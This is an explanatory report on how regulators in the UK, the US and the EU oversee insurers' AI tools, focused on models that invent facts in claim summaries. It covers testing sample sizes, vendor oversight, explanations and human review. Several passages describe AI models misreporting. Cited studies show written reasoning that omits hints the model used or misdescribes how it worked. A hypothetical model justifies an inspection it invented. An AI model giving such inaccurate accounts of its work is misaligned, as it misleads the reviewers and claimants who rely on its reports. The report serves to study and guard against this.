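The UK relies on general conduct rules rather than a law on AI, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has no separate list of AI systems that need extra controls. The FCA requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly, and not to reject them unreasonably, whatever tools they use. An insurer that refuses a claim because of an inspection that a model invented would have trouble defending the refusal as reasonable.

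In a July 2026 review commissioned by the FCA, Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, urged it to consider regulating large language models. Seers (2026), in *Financial Services’ AI Dangers Highlighted by Regulator’s Review*, reports that Mills recommended the FCA decide within three to six months whether to look at AI models outside its current remit. The FCA does not have to follow the recommendation.

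Mills was mostly concerned with consumers who ask chatbots such as ChatGPT for financial advice without realising that the usual protections do not apply. New rules for those chatbots would not directly change how an insurer summarises a claim, because the FCA already regulates insurers. His warning that financial companies depend on a handful of technology providers is more relevant to insurers. If many of them use the same model, one bad update could introduce the same error into all their files.

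### Six systems compared

The table assumes private insurers and individual customers. "ECDIS only" means that Colorado's regulation applies only if the system uses external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS) and the policy is life, private motor or health. The AI Act column shows whether a system is on the Act's high-risk list.

| System | NAIC bulletin, where adopted | Colorado | New York letter | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | EIOPA Opinion | UK conduct rules |
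|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor photo estimate | Yes | Probably not | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claim summary | Yes, if it supports a decision | ECDIS only; never for homes | No | No | Yes, perhaps lightly | Yes |
| Fraud flag on a claim | Yes | ECDIS only | No | No, if a separate system | Yes | Yes |
| Life underwriting extraction | Yes | ECDIS only | Probably | Probably, unless exempt | Only if not high-risk | Yes |
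| Health pre-authorisation | Yes | ECDIS only; medical records do not count | No | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Letter denying a claim | Yes | ECDIS only | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Colorado's regulation and the AI Act are the only binding rules here written specifically for AI or algorithms, and neither has an unqualified "Yes" for any of the six systems. Neither applies to a summary of a home claim, so any protection the couple have against the invented inspection comes from ordinary claims law and guidance on how to apply it. The life insurance applicant may eventually have more protection, but only if the extraction tool counts as high-risk.

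## What must be tested, and who can test a vendor's model

Where one of these rules does cover an extraction tool or a claim summary, it usually requires somebody to test the system, but it rarely specifies what to measure, how many errors are too many or how many files to check. An insurer can therefore meet its testing duty without learning how often its model reports an inspection that never happened. If the insurer rents the model from another company, that company can also change the model after the test.

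### What the rules require

According to Kennedys' *Understanding the NAIC Model AI Bulletin*, the bulletin says an insurer's AIS Program should include validation, testing and retesting "as necessary" to assess how well a system's outputs generalise to new cases. An insurer can compare a system's performance before and after launch, and can also validate it against expert review. Expert review suits claim summaries because an adjuster can read the file and mark the summary's errors. But "as necessary" leaves the insurer to decide when to carry out this review and how many files to include.

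The bulletin also lists model drift among the things to assess, but only for predictive models. State versions such as the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025) define generative AI. The general duty to test covers generative systems, but the bulletin does not adapt that duty to them.

Colorado's governance regulation is more specific about documentation. The Colorado Division of Insurance requires insurers to document how they test and validate outside data and the models that use it. Insurers must also keep an inventory with version control, explain any material change to it, and describe how they monitor performance, "including accounting for model drift". The only quantitative tests in the regulation are for racial discrimination, so an insurer could meet every requirement without setting a target for accuracy.

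In Europe, EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) expects insurers to keep their systems accurate and robust throughout their use, in proportion to the risk, but it sets no minimum.

The EU's AI Act will be stricter for high-risk systems once its duties for them apply. Article 9 requires the provider to test a system before launch against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, consistent performance over the system's life and resilience to errors. The provider must also state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. For example, the provider of a life underwriting tool might commit to at most one wrong value in 1,000 before it sees the results. But the provider chooses the metric, and an average over all fields could hide the few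 values that the model made up.

An insurer that only uses such a system has a lighter duty to monitor it. Under Article 26, financial institutions meet that duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law, which for an insurer means Solvency II.

| Rule | Monitoring | Accuracy metric | Threshold | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC bulletin | Retesting as necessary; drift checks for predictive models | Insurer chooses | None | None |
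| Colorado regulation | Documented, including drift | Insurer chooses | None | None |
| EIOPA Opinion | Throughout the system's use | Insurer chooses | None | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | By the provider after launch; by insurers under Solvency II | Provider chooses and declares | Provider sets in advance | None |

There are good reasons not to set error thresholds in law. An error rate of 1% might be tolerable for the dates of phone calls but not for diagnoses, and a threshold that was hard to meet in 2024 would be far too easy for the models of 2026. Regulators could still require insurers to set their own thresholds and write them down before testing, as the AI Act does for providers.

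### Drift monitoring needs an outcome

Monitoring for drift works well when predictions can later be compared with actual outcomes. Suppose a pricing formula predicts 500 claims a quarter from a group of drivers. Chance alone would typically move the count up or down by about 22. If the next three quarters bring 510, 545 and 590 claims, the insurer can see that the formula is underpredicting by a growing margin and can refit it without reviewing individual claim files.

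A claim summary can't be checked later against such a number, and if the model starts fabricating more details, the change may barely show in the insurer's payments and denials. Changes in the inputs are also harder to spot. An analyst can plot the ages of this year's drivers against last year's, but a similar chart of claim files might not show that local builders have adopted an invoice layout that the model misreads.

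Some generated output can eventually be checked against facts. A repair bill follows most photo estimates, and a surveyor may visit a warehouse whose age a model extracted from a letter. The insurer can then track errors much as it would for a score, but only in the cases that somebody checked.

To test summaries and letters, an insurer could run the same few hundred old files, whose contents people have verified, through the model every month. Worse results would suggest that the model or its instructions had changed. Because the test files stay the same, this would not detect changes in incoming files, so the insurer would still have to check fresh samples.

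### How many files to check

Suppose a share *p* of an insurer's summaries contains an invented fact. A summary picked at random is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the solution is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

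| Files checked, with no errors | True rate is probably below | Files that could still be affected, out of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

Each limit holds with 95% confidence. A single error among 300 files raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, or roughly 3,200 files.

The rule assumes that the checker notices every error. If she catches only 80% of them, a clean sample of 300 shows that the error rate is probably below 1.25%, rather than below 1%. The rule also assumes that the sample is random and comes from the files the insurer wants to know about. If the 300 files are split equally among motor, home, travel and health claims, each line has only 75, and a clean result for health claims shows only that their error rate is probably below 4%.

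Checking larger samples soon takes a lot of staff time. If it takes half an hour to compare a summary with its whole file, 3,000 files take 1,500 hours, which is most of one person's working year. That may be reasonable for an insurer with 200,000 claims, but an insurer with 5,000 claims needs nearly as many checks to support the same statement about its model.

Detecting a change takes even more work than estimating a rate. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the share of affected files has risen from 0.5% to 1%, an insurer would have to check about 4,700 files before the change and another 4,700 after it. It can avoid much of this work by running the old and new versions on the same files and having people read only the cases where the outputs differ. This works better for extracted fields than for summaries, whose wording can vary with every run. The insurer also needs access to both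 versions at once, which depends on the vendor.

### Changes the insurer did not make

A summarising tool can involve two outside companies, the software vendor that sells it and the AI developer whose model it uses. Either can change how the tool behaves. The vendor might rewrite the instructions it sends to the model, and the developer might replace the model. The insurer may have a contract with only the vendor, which can promise notice of the developer's changes only if the developer notifies it.

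Edin Imsirovic of AM Best also raised this problem at the regulators' meeting in August 2026, according to the NAIC's minutes. He said that a vendor's change can affect an insurer's system even if the insurer changes nothing, and that the risks can compound if the insurer does not review the change. An insurer needs to know how the system behaves and be able to test, challenge, override and replace it. Imsirovic noted that the rights to test and to hear about important updates depend on vendor contracts and can be much harder to obtain than controls inside the company.

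An insurer can test a model without seeing inside it by sending in files whose contents it knows and checking the output. Its contract has to allow this testing, keep a version fixed for long enough to finish, and require notice before the next version is released. The NAIC's bulletin encourages insurers to seek contract terms that give them audit rights and require vendors to cooperate with regulators, but only where such terms are appropriate and available. A large insurer may be able to negotiate them, while a small one will often have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Insurers that train their own model, as Travelers did, have more control over when it changes.

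Even a fixed version of a model can become more capable. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models attempted multi-step cyberattacks. Raising the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) improved performance by 59% with no retraining. Approving a model is therefore not the same as approving everything built around it. The same model could become riskier if an insurer lets it make more attempts or gives it wider permissions.

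Like the review for the FCA, Imsirovic warned about many companies depending on the same provider. He pointed out that each insurer may see only its own dependency, and that the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, has raised similar concerns about concentration.

Insurers that use the same model could find its errors more easily if they pooled their test results. Suppose ten insurers use a model, and an update doubles the share of files with errors from 0.5% to 1%. If each insurer checks 300 files, it can expect to find 3 errors instead of 1.5. Finding 3 errors would be weak evidence of a change, because the old version would produce 3 or more about a fifth of the time. Together, the ten can expect to find 30 errors instead of 15, and the old version would almost never produce that many. Insurers have commercial reasons not to share such results,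 but a regulator or trade association could combine them without naming any insurer.

The AI Act gives European insurers some information about the models themselves. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. This information must include the model's intended tasks, release date and architecture, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. It need not include an error rate on claim files, which a developer could hardly supply without the insurer's files. For high-risk systems, Article 25 also requires a written agreement in which suppliers promise the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply.

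### AM Best's advice to regulators

Imsirovic mainly argued that controls should build up in layers. A generative system needs the controls of a predictive system plus some of its own, and an agentic system needs both sets plus further controls.

| Kind of AI | Controls it adds | Evidence that they work |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Independent validation, and a list made in advance of changes that require a new test | The insurer moved a threshold, limited the model's use or added human review after monitoring found a problem |
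| Generative | Records of the prompts in use, and protection for sensitive data | Review becomes closer when the output matters more, and the insurer tests again after a vendor's update |
| Agentic | Approval levels that depend on the action, a way to stop the system and a way to return it to a safe state | The insurer has tested the permissions and can reconstruct what the system did |

The evidence matters because two companies can have the same policy and very different practices. Imsirovic considers a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never leads anyone to change anything. He would rather see an example of a problem that monitoring found and what the company did next.

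The stakes vary within each kind of AI, so Imsirovic listed five factors that should decide how strict the controls are: how important the decision is, how much the system can do alone, whether the company can explain the system's results, how quickly the system can change, and how much the insurer depends on someone else. An agent that makes narrowly defined changes to policies may therefore need less governance than one that pays claims.

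Joshua Hershman, Connecticut's insurance commissioner, asked how regulators should distinguish between levels of governance. Imsirovic said he would look for a pattern rather than a single document. That pattern would include clear testing standards and evidence that the company can respond when a vendor's system changes. He also warned about tools that spread through a company after a successful pilot while the process around them stays the same. A summarising tool tested on simple motor claims might end up summarising injury claims without anyone deciding that it should.

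This advice has no legal force and does not change how AM Best rates insurers. It also rests on limited evidence about what insurers do, because AM Best has no formal process for collecting data on AI governance. Imsirovic said most of what he hears comes from conversations. Insurers are keen to describe how AI will improve their work, but he has not seen much documentation of their controls.

Retesting after every vendor update would be the most useful of these controls against fabrication. But Imsirovic set no sample size either. An insurer that reruns 30 files after each update could show that it had retested, but it would be unlikely to find a rare error.

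### The NAIC's plan for vendors

Most state insurance departments have little direct authority over the companies that supply models. In 2025 the NAIC began drafting a framework to close that gap. Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote the first version and published it for comment on 9 December, according to the minutes of the NAIC (2025).

The NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025) would have required a vendor to register with the state before insurers could use its model for anything with a direct impact on consumers. To register, the vendor would have had to document how it developed, tested and monitored its models, controlled versions, and reported and repaired defects. A state could also have demanded a full filing for a particular model, with test results for accuracy and calibration, a version history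 and a list of expected updates. Regulators could then have approved the model, approved it with conditions or rejected it.

The proposal drew 23 comment letters, and the working group narrowed it. The NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), published on 8 July, differs from the proposal in several ways.

| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
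| Uses covered | Pricing, underwriting, claims, reviews of medical care, marketing and fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance |
| Registration | Compulsory before use | Voluntary, in a registry shared by the states |
| Changes to a model | Vendor notifies regulators of material changes | Vendor notifies the registry of material changes |
| Vendor withholds information | State may disallow the model | State may bar insurers from using the model or data |
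| Annual statement | Senior officer vouches for the governance programme and its compliance with state law | Senior leader vouches for the governance programme and for the data and models' compliance with each state's law |
| Testing for the insurer's own business | Insurer | Insurer |

According to minutes published by the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026), Jason Lapham, the Colorado regulator who chairs the working group, said the change was made because vendors' models are common and consequential in pricing and underwriting, where states already have experience reviewing them. He said claims, fraud detection and other uses could follow in later phases.

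For now, the narrower scope leaves out photo estimates, claim summaries and fraud flags. It may still cover some extraction tools, because the draft's definition of data includes the output of other vendors' models. If a vendor's tool extracts a roof's age and an underwriting model uses it, the age could count as third-party data. A language model that reads a surveyor's letter hardly fits the draft's definition of a model, which is a simplified representation of how risks relate to losses or other insurance outcomes.

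The vendor would then have to document the data's accuracy and completeness and keep an "auditable data lineage", a record of where each item came from. This record could help catch fabrication, because an invented age has no origin to record. It is less clear whether the requirement would apply when an insurer runs a rented model on its own documents, since the insurer might count as the source of the data.

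In August the working group hoped to have the framework ready for possible adoption at the NAIC's autumn meeting. By then it had received 11 more letters, and Lapham said the drafting group would revise the text again.

### Objections and replies

Life insurers questioned whether states have the power to require vendors to register. The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, wrote in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026) that it knew of no insurance code that allows a new registration regime for vendors. It argued that the framework was unnecessary because insurers already answer for the models they use, and proposed a voluntary scheme instead. The July draft largely accepts the objection to compulsory registration. Michael McKenney, a Pennsylvania regulator, defended the voluntary registry partly because the alternatives seemed to require new laws, which might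 differ from state to state.

The American InsurTech Council, which represents technology companies and insurers, argued that fixed compliance costs would push small vendors out of the market and leave insurers dependent on a few large ones. Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025) reports similar worries from the day the first draft appeared, along with requests for a registration that vendors could use in multiple states. The argument has some merit, because vendor oversight is meant to reduce concentration, among other risks. But a single registry should cost less than separate reviews in dozens of states. ZestyAI, which sells property analytics to insurers, supports a single registry for roughly that reason.

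Insurers also disagreed about whether the framework should cover general-purpose models. AHIP, the health insurers' association, wanted to limit it to predictive models and exempt providers such as OpenAI and Google, which might otherwise withdraw from the insurance market. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) thought the developers of the most advanced models were unlikely to register. The InsurTech Council suggested a safe harbour for vendors that serve several industries and get less than a quarter of their business from insurance. This safe harbour would probably cover every major AI developer.

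The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which also represents health insurers, recommended nearly the opposite. It wanted the rules to focus on AI systems, including language models, that generate original output and influence insurance decisions, and not on traditional statistical methods. Its reasoning fits the evidence on fabrication better, because regulators have long experience with pricing formulas and much less with generated text. But AHIP's practical point still holds, because a state insurance department has little leverage over a company for which insurance is a small market. The department may get further by requiring the software vendor between that company and the insurer to show how it tests each new model.

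Proportionality caused less disagreement in principle. AHIP objected that the December draft could cover low-risk customer service chatbots, and one APCIA member thought it might cover even a free internet search. The draft said oversight would match a model's importance, complexity and effect on consumers, but it left key terms such as "data" and "direct consumer impact" undefined. APCIA asked for clearer and more objective criteria for testing and validation. This is a fair request, but it is in tension with insurers' preference for flexible rules, because an objective criterion would probably include a numerical threshold that some insurers would fail to meet.

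Vendors objected most to the annual statement. At the August meeting, Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI said that a vendor cannot promise that its model complies with the law in every state, because it doesn't control how each insurer uses the score. Verisk's representative made a similar point. Wanchin Chou, a Connecticut regulator, replied that vendors have far more staff than regulators and should take responsibility for what they build. Rehor accepted that vendors could vouch for the product they license, and Chou agreed that insurers have responsibilities of their own. The same division would work for a summarising tool, since the vendor can vouch for its own tests but only the insurer can check the tool on the insurer's files.

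Annuity insurers wanted to rely on a vendor's registration in place of some of their own checks. This would save money, but regulators were right to refuse, because a vendor's test on its own documents cannot show how the model handles an insurer's unusual policy wording. Lapham told the working group that registration does not replace an insurer's own due diligence.

Accounts also differ on whether insurers already get the information they need from vendors. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies said its members had not reported trouble getting information from vendors. McKenney, whose department handles about 7,000 property and casualty rate filings, said insurers do not see the details of their vendors' data and models. Both statements could be true if insurers seldom ask for those details.

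Erica Eversman of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute asked why registration should be voluntary if it benefits both regulators and insurers. Lapham expected insurers to encourage their vendors to join. APCIA doubted that the scheme was really voluntary, because a state could still bar a model whose vendor withheld information. That threat may matter less to a general-purpose developer than to a company that sells only to insurers.

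### Connecticut's proposal

Connecticut is moving towards more frequent testing without waiting for the national framework. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on 4 December that insurers would also need mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions.

Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024) notes that when Connecticut adopted the bulletin in February 2024, it added an annual certification that the NAIC's text does not require. But an annual certification poorly suits models that vendors may update several times a year. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Bulletin MC-25* also lists inaccuracies among the risks that AI poses to consumers, along with unfair discrimination and a lack of transparency.

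The benefit of ongoing testing would depend on how many files insurers check and how quickly. Suppose an insurer with 200,000 claims a year checks 25 random summaries every week, and a vendor's update causes the model to invent a fact in 2% of summaries. The first week's sample has about a 40% chance of including an affected summary, and four weeks of samples have an 87% chance. By then the model has produced about 300 affected summaries, which the insurer has to find. An annual test might not have caught the problem for months.

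A system that halts unauthorised actions could stop an agent from deleting claims records or making a payment above its limit. But an agent that approves an ordinary payment for spoiled food because it invented a storm is acting within its authority, so the system would not stop it. To prevent that payment, the insurer would have to check the agent's weather report against the original weather data before sending the money.

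## Explanations and human review

Even a well-tested model will leave invented facts in some files. A customer may notice one if the insurer explains its decision, or an employee may when reviewing the model's work. For example, a couple with storm damage may know that nobody inspected their roof before the storm, but they can object only if the insurer tells them that it relied on an inspection.

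### What insurers must tell customers

The U.S. Fair Credit Reporting Act, in title 15 of the U.S. Code, requires insurers to give notice when they rely on a consumer report, which is a file from a company such as a credit bureau. According to FindLaw's *Consumer Reports*, these files may cover medical conditions, driving records and hazardous sports as well as credit, and the notice requirement applies to existing policyholders as well as applicants. The insurer must name the agency that supplied the report and explain how to get a free copy and dispute errors. If the insurer used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

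The customer learns from this notice where the information came from but not why the insurer decided as it did. If the report is correct but the insurer's model misread it, the customer will find nothing to dispute in the free copy. The act also has a rule for information from other third parties, but it covers only credit decisions unless the information comes from a company in the same corporate group. A life insurer that gets a medical report directly from an applicant's doctor therefore probably doesn't have to give notice under this act, even if its model outputs a diagnosis that isn't in the report.

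State rules go further. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* requires insurers to give people the "information necessary to take meaningful action" after an adverse decision based on outside data. The regulation does not list the required information, and it lets insurers provide it through their existing complaint and appeal procedures.

New York's circular letter is more specific, though it covers only underwriting and pricing. Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024) explains that the notice should give the specific source of the information behind the decision, disclose any use of AI or outside data, and describe how to request the data. An insurer cannot justify a vague notice by saying that a vendor's algorithm is secret. If it finds someone ineligible for a faster, automated application process, it must give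 the reason within 15 days. Foley & Lardner's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues New Guidance* (2024) adds that the stated reasons should detail all the information the insurer relied on.

The requirement to name a source could catch a fabrication before the letter goes out. An employee who has to name the source of "former smoker" would search the medical report and find nothing. But if software fills in the source, it may enter "medical report", and the applicant would have to request the data to discover the mistake.

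In the EU, data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that the company must also explain any discrepancy between the actual result and the one it gave the customer. A plausible explanation written after the decision would therefore not satisfy the ruling unless it matched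 what the system did.

This right covers decisions made solely by automated means, so an insurer could argue that it does not apply when an underwriter makes the final decision. The same court weakened that argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A court might treat a model's risk rating the same way, but a summary of a medical report is less like a score. For high-risk systems, Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

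EIOPA's Opinion applies more widely. Insurers should be able to explain outcomes meaningfully and adapt the explanation to its recipient, according to Linklaters' *EU insurance supervisor guides firms on managing AI risks*. However, EIOPA makes an exception for some systems that process images, videos or text. If an insurer cannot fully explain such a system and has no suitable alternative, it may compensate with other measures, such as human oversight. European supervisors may thus accept human review in place of a full explanation for the systems most likely to invent facts.

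Supervisors can get more information than customers can. Colorado can request the governance records its regulation requires, and the insurer must produce them even when a vendor holds them. In Texas, the insurance commissioner can at any time inspect an automated system used to review medical care, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). These powers are better suited to examining how a system works in general than to finding one false sentence, unless the insurer also keeps the model's inputs and outputs for each case.

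### Reasons from a rating formula

Explaining a price is fairly easy when a formula sets it. Suppose an insurer starts with $1,000 a year and multiplies by 1.20 for a roof more than 15 years old, 1.25 for two past claims and 0.90 for a good credit-based insurance score. The price is

$1,000 × 1.20 × 1.25 × 0.90 = $1,350.

To rank the reasons, the insurer can set one factor at a time to 1 and recalculate the price. Without the claims the price would be $1,080, and with a newer roof it would be $1,125. The claims add $270 and the roof adds $225, so the letter lists the claims first.

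Even here, the ranking depends on the comparison. If the average customer has a factor of 1.05 for the roof and 1.15 for claims, the roof makes this price 14% higher than average and the claims make it 9% higher, so the roof now ranks first. Both rankings are correct, as long as the insurer is clear about which comparison it made.

These reasons also help when an input is wrong. If a language model reads the date on the couple's invoice as 2008 instead of 2014, the formula charges them for an 18-year-old roof. Because the letter describes the formula accurately, it gives the roof's age as a reason. The couple discover the error and send in the invoice, and the price falls to $1,125.

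### Why a 200-page file is harder

For more complicated predictive models, insurers can use feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output. A common method uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members:

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is a set of inputs that excludes input *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in *S*. The sum runs over every such set. The method averages the change in output from adding input *i* over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

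Three rating factors give only eight sets to try, but the pages of a 200-page claim file give 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Software can estimate the values from a sample of sets, but with 1,000 sets averaging 100 pages each, explaining one sentence would still require running the model on 100,000 pages. Pages are also crude inputs, because one page can contain twenty facts. Dividing the file into sentences would make the explanation more precise but the calculation far larger.

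A simpler test removes one page at a time, but it fails when the same information appears on more than one page. Suppose an invoice and a surveyor's letter both give the roof's age. Removing either page does not change the output, because the model can still read the age on the other, so neither page appears to matter. The Shapley method would give each page half the credit.

Neither method shows whether a page that influenced the output also supports it, which is the bigger problem when the model fabricates something. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output with every page and the output with none. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of reporting worn shingles when it sees no pages and a 70% chance when it sees the whole file. The method divides those 60 percentage points among the pages. Most might go to a roofer's advertisement that mentions shingles, although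 no page describes an inspection. An adjuster who sees the advertisement highlighted could easily mistake it for evidence.

Attribution can still help an insurer spot sentences that may not depend on the file. If the model is 70% likely to write a sentence with or without the file, it is probably repeating something common in its training data. But the insurer has to measure that likelihood, either from probabilities that the vendor may not supply or by running the model many times. A page citation is easier to obtain and more useful to an adjuster, though models sometimes cite the wrong place.

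### When the model explains itself

An insurer can also ask the model to explain its decision. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but experiments in 2025 showed that this reasoning can be an incomplete record of how they reached the decision.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint, so more detail did not indicate that an explanation was complete.

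*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined a model's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. The model gave the correct answer, but when the researchers asked how it had found it, the model instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

Models can also justify contradictory answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models questions in reversed pairs, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the opposite. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of this behaviour ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude's explanations look unreliable in the test with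 hints but almost perfect in this one, so a single figure for how faithful a model's explanations are would mean little.

All these models are now outdated, and none of the experiments used claim files. But the experiments show that a model's explanation is also generated text, which the model can fabricate. If an adjuster asks why the summary recommends a lower payment for the couple's roof, the model might reply that the inspection before the storm found bare patches on the south slope, even though that inspection never happened. The extra detail makes the false statement more convincing.

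In this example, the explanation may be faithful to the model, because the invented inspection did lead to the recommendation, even though the file does not support it. An explanation can also match the file but not the model's actual reasons. For instance, a model might be influenced by a claimant's name but justify its recommendation by correctly stating that a receipt is missing. An adjuster can discover the invented inspection by searching the file, but even a careful reading would not reveal the influence of the name. For ordinary claims decisions, asking the model for the page that supports each fact is therefore more useful than asking for its reasoning.

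### Laws that require a human decision

Lawmakers have gone furthest in requiring human review in health insurance, where a wrong denial can delay treatment. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that Congress has not passed significant legislation on AI in healthcare, while many states have. According to Digital Health Insights, which cites KFF's research, nine states had laws specifically about AI in coverage decisions by April 2026.

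California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues can make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A doctor who reads only a model's summary might not meet that standard if the summary omits a failed earlier treatment. The law also requires insurers to assess and revise their tools periodically to make them as accurate as possible.

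KFF describes how other states emphasise different protections. Illinois requires that a "clinical peer" make any denial based on medical necessity. Alabama requires insurers that use AI for prior authorisation to base the decision on the patient's clinical history and circumstances. Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to patients, providers, the public and the state insurance department.

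A similar federal rule applies to Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers cover older Americans. The plans cannot decide whether care is necessary using software that ignores a patient's circumstances, and a health professional must review each denial made on grounds of medical necessity. Rules for Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make a denial but do not mention AI.

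These state laws have two large gaps. Most cover only judgements about medical necessity, so they may not apply when an insurer denies a claim because the policy excludes the treatment. A clinician may therefore not have to review the case, even if a model generated an exclusion that is not in the policy. State laws also generally do not apply to health plans that private employers fund themselves, which cover most workers with employer insurance. Federal law requires a "full and fair" review of those workers' claims, but the Department of Labor has not explained what that means for AI.

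But an employer can set its own conditions. In September 2026, Connecticut announced rules for insurers' use of AI in its health plans for state employees and members of its Partnership Plan. The plans have more than 270,000 members (Udoma, 2026, *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*). State comptroller Sean Scanlon wants legislators to extend similar rules to all state-regulated plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). Private employers could put similar conditions in their contracts with the companies that process their claims.

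Insurers say they already keep people in charge. Susan Halpin of the Connecticut Association of Health Plans told reporters that all its members rely on a "Human-in-the-Loop" for critical decisions, according to Government Technology's *Connecticut bill would prohibit using AI in patient care*. Many insurers also pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review prior authorisation denials involving clinical issues. Neither statement specifies how much of the file the reviewer reads, which is a central question in the lawsuits over automated denials.

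### The lawsuits over automated denials

In 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the company used these estimates to override doctors and stop paying for care too early, and that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. Few patients appeal, so this does not show that 90% of all denials were wrong. UnitedHealth replied that the tool only guides staff and does not make coverage decisions.

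In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let the contract claims continue, partly because the insurance documents described clinical staff and doctors as making the decisions. An insurer's promise of human review can therefore have legal consequences even where no AI law applies. Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool.

Another suit concerns a Cigna system that compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of approved tests and procedures. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used the system to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and described the system as a simple way to speed up payments. KFF Health News also describes reports of algorithms that rapidly denied claims, apparently with little review.

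The UnitedHealth tool predicts a number from data about past patients, and the Cigna system matched codes, so neither was a foundation model. KFF also describes a Department of Labor case against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims in bulk without assessing each patient's medical need. That case, which may not have involved AI, was settled with a fund for the patients. As of May 2026, the patients' class actions over algorithms were still in the courts.

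These cases are better evidence about human review than about fabrication. No doctor can compare a claim with a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, whatever kind of program recommended the denial. If a language model made the recommendation, a rushed review might be harder to recognise, because the file would contain a fluent explanation specific to the patient.

### How often reviewers catch errors

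Controlled studies can measure this directly because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from AI.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
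| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right, but more than doubled it when the suggestion was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists misread most of those scans. If an insurer gives routine summaries to its newest adjusters, they might perform well except when the model is wrong.

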